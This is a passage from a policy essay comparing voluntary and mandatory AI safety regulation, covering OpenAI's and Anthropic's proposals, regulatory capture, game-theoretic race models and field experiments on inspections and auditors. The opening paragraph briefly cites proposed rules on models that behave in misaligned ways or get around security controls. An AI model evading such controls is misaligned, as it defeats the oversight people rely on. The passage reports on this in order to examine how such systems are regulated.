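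Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national rules on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the proposed requirements included monitoring models for misaligned behaviour, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and alignment tests that models must pass before release.

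OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly over who could stop a release. OpenAI published a plan eight days before Anthropic's framework, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block deployment. OpenAI later asked for gates, which suggests that a model could fail, but Pielemeier and colleagues found that the company's main policy statements did not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. If the evaluator lacks that power, a developer could publish a bad test result and release the model anyway.

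Congress has passed neither plan. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing by federal evaluators and, as the Hoover Institution notes, ruled out being read as authorising mandatory licensing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook to change when Democrats take both houses in January, though the White House may resist them.

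### Regulatory capture and the cost of compliance

A company that asks for regulation may be hoping for an advantage over its competitors. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule may be worth a lot of money to a few firms, which will pay to lobby for it, while each customer loses too little to fight back. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where trucks competed most directly with the railways.

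Critics see the same thing happening in AI. Gizmodo describes OpenAI's campaign in the states as an effort to make the rules as favourable to the company as possible. The Next Web observes that a well-resourced developer already does everything on OpenAI's September list, so the law would require nothing new of a large company, while a smaller one would have to set up a department to comply.

Compliance costs that don't grow with the size of a company weigh more heavily on small companies, whatever the measured costs of the first state laws. If compliance costs $5 million a year, for example, it takes 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $50 million.

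The usual reply is to exempt small companies. For a company at Anthropic's threshold of $500 million in revenue, the same $5 million would be 1 per cent of revenue. The threshold is also some evidence that Anthropic isn't mainly trying to keep out newcomers, since it would exempt them. But Anthropic's most serious competitors are other very large companies, so it loses little by exempting small ones. The exemption also leaves a gap in safety, because a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would escape the rules until it earned or spent enough, even if the model exceeded the computing threshold. Anthropic accepts that the computing threshold may have to be replaced by one based on what models can do, but it would keep the financial test.

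Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Brookings Institution, September 2026) that AI developers need to make decisions in the public interest and that self-regulation is not enough to ensure they do. Elsewhere, Wheeler writes that "Power does not regulate itself" and asks whether those who hold the power or democratic institutions will write its rules. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the September accord left the companies free to decide how much oversight they would have. Brookings discloses that Google, Amazon and Meta are among its donors, but Wheeler's conclusion does not obviously serve their interests.

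On this view, the risk of capture is a reason to design the regulator carefully rather than leave matters to the industry, which has even more influence over rules it writes itself. A legislature can require public hearings, judicial review and equal treatment of competitors. It can also stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. These safeguards can weaken. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, must have more public than industry representatives on its board, yet people still worry that the public members' conflicts of interest will change over time.

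Stigler's argument still partly applies even to a well-designed agency. A company can ignore a voluntary standard that its rivals have shaped in their own favour, but it cannot ignore a law. The more power a regulator has to block releases, the more a competitor gains from influencing it.

### Outdated rules and inexperienced agencies

Wheeler wants binding rules, but writes in *Governing the AI Transition* (2026) that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today", which is an argument against writing the rules too early. A threshold based on computing power, for example, becomes too high if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less of it. The law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted in a City Journal article that favours self-regulation, says that regulators' ambition exceeds their administrative capacity. The article goes further and says that nobody in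 government can or should try to work out how to regulate AI.

The best way to keep a statute from going out of date is to limit it to general duties and leave the details to an agency that can revise them. Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. Those developers would at first have to submit risk reports every six months, and more often if progress accelerates. An agency with this much freedom can keep up better with the technology, but it also has more room for favouritism and error, and Anthropic itself wants limits on its discretion. Those limits will slow some revisions, so a legislature has to accept either rules that lag somewhat or an agency that is harder to hold to account.

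Regulators also struggle to hire experts, because developers can pay them far more. The team enforcing Europe's AI Act has 36 people, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's plan would reduce the number of experts the government needs at first, because independent evaluators would examine the models and the agency would check that the evaluators had the necessary skill, time and access. But evaluators are also in short supply, and Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluation does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology says much the same about the institutions OpenAI's plan depends on.

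If the agency may act only on listed violations, its staff could believe that a model was dangerous but be unable to stop it because a qualified evaluator had disagreed. Giving officials more discretion would solve this only if they knew enough to use it well. In the longer term, Anthropic proposes that the government build its own capacity to evaluate models, which would eventually supplement or replace the private evaluators.

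### How regulation could increase the risk

The objections so far are that regulation might achieve little or cost too much. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay on an online forum, makes the more serious claim that regulation could make people less safe. The essay consists of four short fictional stories, each about a different way this could happen.

In one story, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to work instead on its trouble recognising faces with tattoos or piercings, because the regulator will not approve the model until she fixes it. The natural reply is to write narrower rules. Anthropic's four categories exclude face recognition but include loss of control, which is closer to what the researcher fears. The problem would remain, though, because experts disagree about how to make AI safe, any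 list of required tests will leave something out, and a company under pressure will assign its safety staff to whatever the law demands.

In a second story, the agency refuses computing time to people who want to run a harmless experiment to understand how models work, while it approves huge projects by defence contractors, whose requests fit its forms. A law that regulates only the release of models by very large developers would avoid this, since small research groups would never need permission. Amodei's proposed speed limits are more likely to cause this problem, because they would govern research inside the companies. Officials would have to distinguish work that makes models safer from work that makes them more capable, and the same experiment often does both.

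In the third story, the United States bans most AI work after a public panic. Researchers move abroad, and within one to four years the world faces the same danger, but development now happens in countries that care less about safety. This is a strong argument against a ban in one country but a much weaker one against mandatory tests, which cost a developer far less than leaving the American market would. Amodei himself opposes a halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Still, Meta's worry that the United States could lose its lead through delays applies to mandatory tests too.

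In the last story, a licensing law forbids the most useful open models, and three companies that can afford to comply come to dominate the economy. This is close to Howard's argument about concentrated power. Exempting small developers answers part of that argument, but no size threshold settles what to do about an open model from a large developer. A legislature would have to decide whether publishing such a model was more dangerous than leaving it in a few companies' hands.

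The essay does not predict that all four stories will come true, and some of them rule others out. It gives no probabilities, so it cannot show that regulation would do more harm than good. The stories are more useful for comparing laws. They count most against broad bans and licences for research, and least against a duty on a few very large companies to test for named dangers before release.

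## What game-theoretic models show

Supporters of voluntary measures and supporters of statutes disagree about how competing developers would behave under each. Researchers cannot observe the same industry under both approaches, so some use game-theoretic models. They list the players, the choices open to each and the payoffs from every combination of choices, then work out how the players would behave. The six-company example was a small model of this kind, but it did not include a race or a chance of disaster.

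*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studied a race with both features. It compared a penalty on all unsafe work with a penalty only on companies that had pledged to work safely and then broke the pledge, and concluded that the pledges did better. That conclusion depends mainly on the assumptions that somebody punishes the companies that cheat and that a disaster hurts nobody outside the race.

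### The race

Two companies compete to dominate a field of AI, which takes *W* steps of development. A company that works safely completes one step per round and pays a cost *c* each time. A company that works unsafely completes *s* steps per round at no extra cost. The first to finish takes a prize *B*, and companies that tie split it. A company that works unsafely throughout has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. In each round, the companies also divide a small market income in proportion to their speed.

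In their calculations, Han and colleagues set *W* at 100, *s* at 1.5 and the prize at 10,000, against a market income of 4 and a safety cost of 1 per round. The prize outweighs the income and the safety cost so heavily that we can ignore both. The model measures success by average earnings per round, so a prize that arrives sooner counts for more.

Two safe companies share a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, so each earns 50 per round. Two unsafe companies finish in about 67 rounds and would each earn 75 per round, but the probability *p* of disaster reduces the average to 75(1 − *p*). An unsafe company racing against a safe one takes the whole prize and averages 150(1 − *p*) per round, while its rival gets nothing.

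| Risk of disaster, *p* | Each of two safe companies | Each of two unsafe companies | Unsafe company with a safe rival | Safe company with an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 67.5 | 135 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

The two companies are jointly better off working safely when *B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W*, which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. With *s* = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33. Below it, both companies do better by working unsafely, because the gain from reaching the prize earlier outweighs the risk.

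To find out what companies would choose, Han and colleagues model a population of 100 companies that learn by imitation. From time to time, a company compares its earnings with another's and tends to copy whichever strategy earned more, or it tries a strategy at random. In a large population, safe work is more likely than unsafe work to take over if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Summed over the two kinds of rival, safe work earns *B*/2*W* and unsafe work earns (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/2*W*). Safe work therefore earns more when 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78 for *s* = 1.5.

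When the risk is below 0.33, unsafe work is best for the companies, and they choose it. When it is above 0.78, safe work is best, and they choose it without outside pressure. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all do better with safe work but end up choosing unsafe work. According to Han and colleagues, intervention is needed only in this middle range.

Companies can remain unsafe even when the risk is above the upper threshold. At a risk of 0.9, for example, a company with an unsafe rival earns 7.5 by working unsafely and nothing by working safely, so if every company is already unsafe, none gains by being the first to change. Safety spreads in the model because companies meet a mixture of rivals and copy the successful ones, but a real developer may have only a few rivals.

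The upper threshold also rises with the number of racers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the race model, puts it at 0.94 for five companies, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe company that wins. The lower threshold stays at 0.33. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result, that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. This counts against Meta's view that several frontier developers would keep one another safe, although the race model leaves out the defensive uses of AI that Meta's argument relies on.

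In a very long race, the advice can reverse. The prize is so distant that companies depend on their market income, and the 2019 paper found conditions in which they are so careful that they reduce their own earnings. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking in those conditions. A policymaker using the model would need to know how long and how dangerous the race was.

### Pledges compared with blanket penalties

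In the model, a penalty slows unsafe companies down. Suppose it cuts their speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so that any unsafe company loses to a safe rival. At a risk of 0.6, switching to safe work raises the companies' earnings from 30 to 50, but at a risk of 0.1 it lowers them from 67.5 to 50, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by penalising unsafe work only when the risk was high enough, but it would have to know *p* and *s* while the technology was still new.

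Han and colleagues therefore let the companies decide whether to pledge. A pledge takes effect only if both companies in a race make it, and only a company that breaks such a pledge faces a penalty. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Pledges? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps pledges and punishes | Yes | Safe if the rival has pledged too, otherwise unsafe; gives up some speed to slow a cheat |
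| Keeps pledges, never punishes | Yes | The same, but leaves the punishing to others |
| Cheats | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Takes risks openly | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe without a pledge | No | Always safe |

A company that keeps its pledges works safely only with a partner that has also pledged. If its rival openly takes risks, it works unsafely too, so the rival gets no head start and both earn 75(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk. Two companies that keep their pledges earn 50 each, minus the small cost of making the agreement. At a risk of 0.6, two companies working unsafely earn only 30 each, so pledging spreads. At a risk of 0.1, they earn 67.5 each, so companies decline to pledge and nobody punishes them for it. Ignoring the cost of the agreement, the two payoffs are equal at a risk of about 0.33. Companies therefore pledge in almost exactly the cases where safe work is better for both,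 and no regulator has to estimate the risk.

The simulations match this reasoning. Open risk-takers dominate at low risk, and companies that keep and enforce pledges dominate in the lower part of the middle zone. At higher risks, most companies act safely without a pledge.

Without punishment, the scheme would fail in much of the middle zone. At a risk of 0.6, a company that pledges and then cheats earns 60 against an honest partner, more than the 50 it would get by keeping its word. Punishing a cheat also must not slow the honest company too much. If the honest company gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 off the cheat's, it moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5, so the honest company wins. If it has to give up 1, it stops and the cheat still wins. In simulations of this second case, some cheats survive.

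Han and colleagues found that having an outside institution do the punishing worked about as well. They suggest enforcing the pledges through legal contracts, but a contract between American rivals to develop more slowly could break antitrust law, as the analysis of agreed pauses showed. In either version, joining is voluntary, but those who join are punished if they break their pledges. The result therefore supports self-regulation with sanctions, but not unenforced pledges such as the accord of September 2026.

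The scheme also works badly when a developer refuses to join. In a two-company race, if one company refuses, the other works unsafely as well. The threat of this response persuades companies to pledge in the model, but if one refuses anyway, carrying out the threat doubles the number of unsafe companies.

### Harm to people outside the race

Han and colleagues call an outcome socially best when it gives the racing companies the highest average earnings. The 2019 paper also considers disasters that hit both the company responsible and its safe rival. In a short race, including these disasters does not change either threshold, because a safe company that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. Neither paper counts losses to anyone other than the racing companies.

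We can add external harm to the model with one more term. Suppose that a disaster at an unsafe company costs outsiders *h* times that company's half-share of the prize. Each of two unsafe companies still earns 75(1 − *p*) on average but now also causes expected harm of 75*ph*. Safe work is better for everyone taken together if 1 > *s*(1 − *p* − *ph*), which gives

*p* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*).

With *s* = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33 when outsiders lose nothing. It falls to 0.17 when they lose as much as the company's half-share (*h* = 1), and to 0.03 when they lose nine times as much (*h* = 9). If the prize were worth $100 billion, *h* = 9 would mean $450 billion in damage. Amodei fears an attack that does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which at that prize would be several times the half-share. A larger prize would lower *h*.

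As in the six-company example, harm to outsiders doesn't change the companies' decisions, so they still pledge only when the risk to themselves exceeds 0.33. At a risk of 0.1 with *h* = 9, each unsafe company earns 67.5 and causes expected harm of 67.5, so its work is worth nothing on balance, while safe work would be worth 50. The blanket penalty now gives the right result, unlike the freedom not to pledge. With *h* = 1, however, unsafe work at the same risk is still worth 67.5 − 7.5 = 60, so a blanket penalty would still be over-regulation.

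The comparison between pledges and penalties therefore depends on the size of the external harm. It also depends on how much people outside the companies gain from getting the technology early, because that gain would raise the threshold again. The low-risk zone exists only because Han and colleagues count earnings per round. If a prize were worth the same whenever it arrived, the companies would gain nothing as a group from racing, and any risk of disaster would make safe work better for them.

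*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a more flexible model with the same gap between private and public interests. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction of their top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. The firms race when this shared risk is low. When it is high enough, racing cannot last, and each firm holds back out of self-interest, without a contract or a regulator. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist.

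In the simplest case, the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety knowledge. Keeping pace with safety is then worth more to both firms than racing if the risk exceeds (1 − *g*) times the growth rate of their profits when they race, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If racing makes profits grow by 20 per cent a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the risk must exceed 10 per cent a year for restraint to be worth more than racing. At 5 per cent a year, both firms would earn more on average by racing, although the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 39 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

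In these models, secrecy also makes restraint harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay, the firm can build a bigger lead before they respond, so it gains more by abandoning restraint. This supports giving outsiders access to developers' internal models, whether the law requires it or the companies arrange it themselves.

### Competition that makes products safer

Competition works against safety in these races, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which it can promote safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each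 agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from the others. Because part of its gain comes from their losses, the agencies together spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Suppose there are five agencies whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. For a given effort by the provider, Tsoy's formulas then imply that the agencies use about 53 per cent more safety data than is best for industry profit. That is still about 3 per cent less than would be best for profits and customers' gains from the product combined.

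The provider has a weaker incentive because its safety training benefits every agency, but it recovers only part of that value through fees. With a flat subscription and half of the bargaining power, it recovers half. The agencies would be willing to pay together for a safer model, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has decided what to spend. As a result, the provider may invest less than would maximise even the industry's own profit.

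This suggests that a rule aimed at the provider would often do more good than one aimed at its customers. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the agencies changes nothing if they already exceed it. Requiring an audit of the provider's model can raise safety, and a moderate requirement can also raise industry profit. If either rule is too strict, firms may give up using AI or the provider may leave the market.

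Under different assumptions, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak rules that apply only to the firms adapting a model can make the final product less safe, while adequate standards for both the model's provider and those firms can benefit them all. This suggests that proposals like Howard's, which would regulate uses of AI but not its development, could backfire if the rules are weak. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of competition and bargaining. Since these two plausible models differ on whether a weak rule helps or harms, neither is a good enough reason to adopt or reject such a rule.

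Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. The result applies to failures that make a business lose customers, such as a chatbot being rude or misleading, but not to an attack on a hospital that has never dealt with the developer.

### News coverage in place of a regulator

Users can punish careless developers only if they know which ones are careless. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, asked whether journalists could supply that information well enough to replace a regulator. In their model, developers decide whether to pay extra to make a safe product, and users decide whether to adopt it. Users can first consult a careful news outlet, which costs them something and is right with probability *q*, or a careless one, which is free and right half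 the time.

Suppose all users follow the careful outlet, and each adoption earns a developer 0.4. If the outlet is right a fraction *q* of the time, a safe developer wins a fraction *q* of the users and an unsafe one wins 1 − *q*, so safety pays if 0.4(2*q* − 1) exceeds the cost of safety. If safety costs 0.1, the outlet has to be right more than 62.5 per cent of the time, and if it costs 0.3, more than 87.5 per cent.

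Good coverage also tends not to last, because once most products are safe, users can save money by adopting everything without checking. Unsafe developers then return to exploit them, careful reporting becomes worth paying for again, and the cycle restarts. The outcome also depends on the starting mixture of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million mixtures, and 38.6 per cent ended with only unsafe products and no users. Simulated populations that occasionally experimented did escape this state.

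Press coverage has changed AI companies' conduct before. After the news site Vox exposed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising OpenAI, the company dropped them. But in the model, coverage works only because users can refuse a product, and the model includes only harm to those users. It leaves out people injured by someone else's AI system, who can't protect themselves by refusing to buy it. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues themselves think government enforcement is needed to ensure safety in all circumstances.

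### How far the models apply to real developers

A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which is enough to refute some sweeping claims. Han and colleagues show that penalising all unsafe work can be worse than enforcing pledges, though it can also be better once external harm is included. Tsoy shows that competition doesn't always reduce safety. These calculations don't establish which case frontier AI resembles. That would require values for *p*, *s* and *h*, and the value of 1.5 for *s* is only an illustration. If unsafe work were 10 per cent faster, the middle zone would run from 0.09 to 0.70.

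The structure of the race is also uncertain. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most models of the race assume that the winner takes everything, although several AI products may be able to coexist. Han acknowledges that the race model allows companies to work only wholly safely or wholly unsafely in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022). Han also reports that the conflict between private and common interests shrinks when some companies have many more connections than others.

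The assumption that companies learn by imitation is especially doubtful for catastrophes. At a risk of 0.1, nine out of ten unsafe companies prosper and others copy them. Copying is sensible if the tenth company only goes bankrupt, but if its failure were a global disaster, there might be no later race in which companies could act on what they learned.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the race with pairs of online volunteers. They told the volunteers they were rival companies and let them choose safe or unsafe work in each round, with *s* = 1.5. The winner received a bonus worth £2 but could lose everything earned in the race. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9.

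The theory predicts that people will work unsafely at the two lower risk levels and mostly safely at the highest. In the main analysis of 338 people, participants chose unsafe work 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time, from the lowest risk level to the highest. The researchers had planned to compare maximum risks of 0.6 and 0.9, and found no difference between them. The 64 per cent figure is weaker evidence because the researchers added the lowest-risk group later, and it contained a much larger share of South Africans than the other groups.

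Players' choices followed their rivals' choices more closely than they followed the risk. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just made one. This exploratory finding does not prove that one choice caused the next, but it fits the worry that one careless developer makes others careless. A penalty for unsafe work might also change behaviour less than the theory predicts, if people respond to penalties as weakly as they responded to risk. The experiment did not test whether enforced pledges work better than blanket penalties, because players could neither make pledges nor punish each other.

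## Experiments with inspections and auditors

Game theorists usually assume that a penalty changes behaviour and that somebody can tell who deserves it. Researchers have tested both assumptions on real companies, though not on AI developers. The effect of inspections is hard to measure mainly because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Those workplaces have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look harmful. Inspections can also look effective when they aren't, because a very bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one, even without a visit. Choosing workplaces by lottery solves both problems, since the inspected workplaces should otherwise resemble the rest.

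### Workplace inspections in the United States

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 that the agency had not chosen, each matched by industry and region. All were single-site firms. The inspected firms later had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the others and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The data fit reductions of roughly 2 to 18 per cent for injuries and 8 to 51 per cent for costs (95 per cent confidence intervals), so inspections very probably helped, but it is much less clear by how much.

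Levine (2012) testified to a congressional committee about why the team counted injuries from workers' compensation claims and not from the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries without making anyone less safe. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Compensation claims avoid this problem because an inspection does not change anyone's reasons for recording them. Measured by claims, the improvement in safety lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

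The team found no sign that inspections damaged businesses. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6 per cent of the others. For employment, the confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.5 per cent to a rise of 5.8 per cent, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The estimate for sales is much less precise, and a fall of 8 per cent would still fit the data.

The weakest part of the study is the comparison group. Levine and colleagues did not have the list of firms entered in the agency's lottery, so they had to find similar firms themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms that the lottery had chosen, and a few skipped firms may have ended up in the comparison group. A US Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rates the evidence as moderate for this reason, although it notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends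 before the inspections.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme with proper records of the lottery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the national regulator, listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. Each local office said how many on its list it could inspect, and software picked that number at random. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the study, reports the main result for 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those chosen had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time, slightly above the usual limit of 5 per cent, so the foundation calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The researchers again found no significant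 effect on the businesses.

Three per cent is the effect of being chosen in the lottery, so it is not directly comparable with California's 9.4 per cent. OSHA did not inspect every chosen workplace, and it later inspected many of the others. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that an actual inspection prevented 9 per cent of serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. The online appendix allows a rough check. Four years after the lottery, OSHA had inspected about 78 per cent of the chosen workplaces and 28 per cent of the others, so being chosen raised the chance of an inspection by only 50 percentage points. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3.5 per cent over the five years, which suggests that an inspection reduced them by about 3.5 ÷ 0.5 = 7 per cent.

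The two studies therefore agree better than their headline figures suggest, though some of the agreement may be luck. The federal programme covered larger workplaces, and its injury figures came from the employers. If inspections made employers keep fuller records, the true effect was larger than measured. The estimate did rise to 4.0 per cent when the researchers excluded workplaces that OSHA had cited for bad records. But employers may also have hidden injuries to avoid another visit. The 3.5 per cent estimate has a standard error of 1.7, so it only narrowly passes the usual test of statistical significance.

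Even a small reduction in injuries can justify the cost of an inspection. Arnold Ventures estimates that an inspection costs OSHA about $3,400 and, cautiously, that it prevents 0.8 injuries. Johnson and colleagues value a serious injury at about $53,500, so the benefit per inspection is about $43,000, before subtracting what employers spent on improvements.

Johnson and colleagues also tested whether the threat of inspection reduced injuries. Workplaces with injury rates just above the cut-off for OSHA's main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among workplaces that the lottery did not choose, those above the cut-off had no fewer injuries than those below. But OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs changed from year to year. Managers could hardly respond to a threat they didn't know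 about, so an announced threat might still reduce injuries.

### Who pays the auditor

Many safety rules rely on private auditors paid by the companies they audit, rather than on government inspectors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have such an audit every year. As safeguards, auditors must renew their certificates every two years, may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose a customer.

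Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for two years at about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that plants could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, about $900. Other plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, which was usually less than it cost to take all the required samples.
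- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Given the low fees, Duflo and colleagues suspect that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

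| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings actually within the limit in the final survey, all pollutants | 57% | about 60% |

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the reformed system. The new terms must have changed what auditors reported, because more honest auditors joining the scheme cannot explain a difference within the same firms.

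The experiment cannot show how much of the change came from who paid the auditors, because every reformed plant got all the reforms together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this reform had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a well-paid auditor could still take money from the plant for a good report.

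About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower under the reformed system. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution could easily have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of the overall difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings. They tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

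The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, but many remained over the legal limit, so the share of readings within it hardly changed. An honest report also put these plants at the greatest risk of severe punishment. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. The better audits seem to have reduced pollution only where a public agency was likely to punish it. A voluntary audit scheme without sanctions might produce equally honest reports without changing emissions.

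### More inspections or better-aimed ones

The team also tested whether the regulator needed to inspect more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at a random group of Gujarat plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly. In an earlier version of the paper, Pande (2014) reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations, so the programme would have looked very successful if judged only by inspections and citations.

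Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When inspectors could choose, they visited half the plants less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters, and the regulator reserved serious penalties for those polluters. A 2014 working paper by Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost plants about half as much as an ordinary one. Using a model fitted to the experiment, they calculated that inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plants as when the same number were assigned at random. This simulated result is less certain than the small rise in compliance, which the team measured directly.

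Random inspections probably did better in the United States because OSHA chose at random from workplaces it already knew to be dangerous. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could still have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it was likely to prevent the most. In Gujarat, taking away the regulator's choice of which companies to inspect would have made inspections much less effective, even though corruption among auditors was common there and freedom to choose lets an inspector spare a favoured company.

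### A law that customers enforced

After the Rana Plaza clothing factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 workers, the government required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. State enforcement was weak, so 29 foreign clothing buyers, including Walmart and Target, committed to enforcing the rule among their suppliers. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau worked with the buyers to choose at random which half of 84 factories would face enforcement first. The buyers' organisation gave committee members a little training, then checked on the factories for six months through compulsory reports, phone calls and visits.

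Within a few months, the committees were meeting more often and carrying out more risk assessments. An index of compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and an index of physical safety and safety awareness rose by 0.16. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers who sought medical care fell by 15 to 16 per cent. Yet the injury registers that factories keep for the government showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones, and a regulator that looked only at the registers would have concluded that the committees had made the factories more dangerous. Boudreau had expected that stronger committees might make workers and managers more willing to report injuries.

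Only the better-managed factories improved, and workers in the poorly managed ones became less satisfied with their jobs. Four or five months after the first results, compliance was still higher in the factories that had faced enforcement, but the difference in physical safety was no longer statistically significant. Boudreau found no harm to wages or employment, and could rule out a productivity loss larger than about 3 per cent. The buyers' organisation helped fund the research but had no right to review or block the paper.

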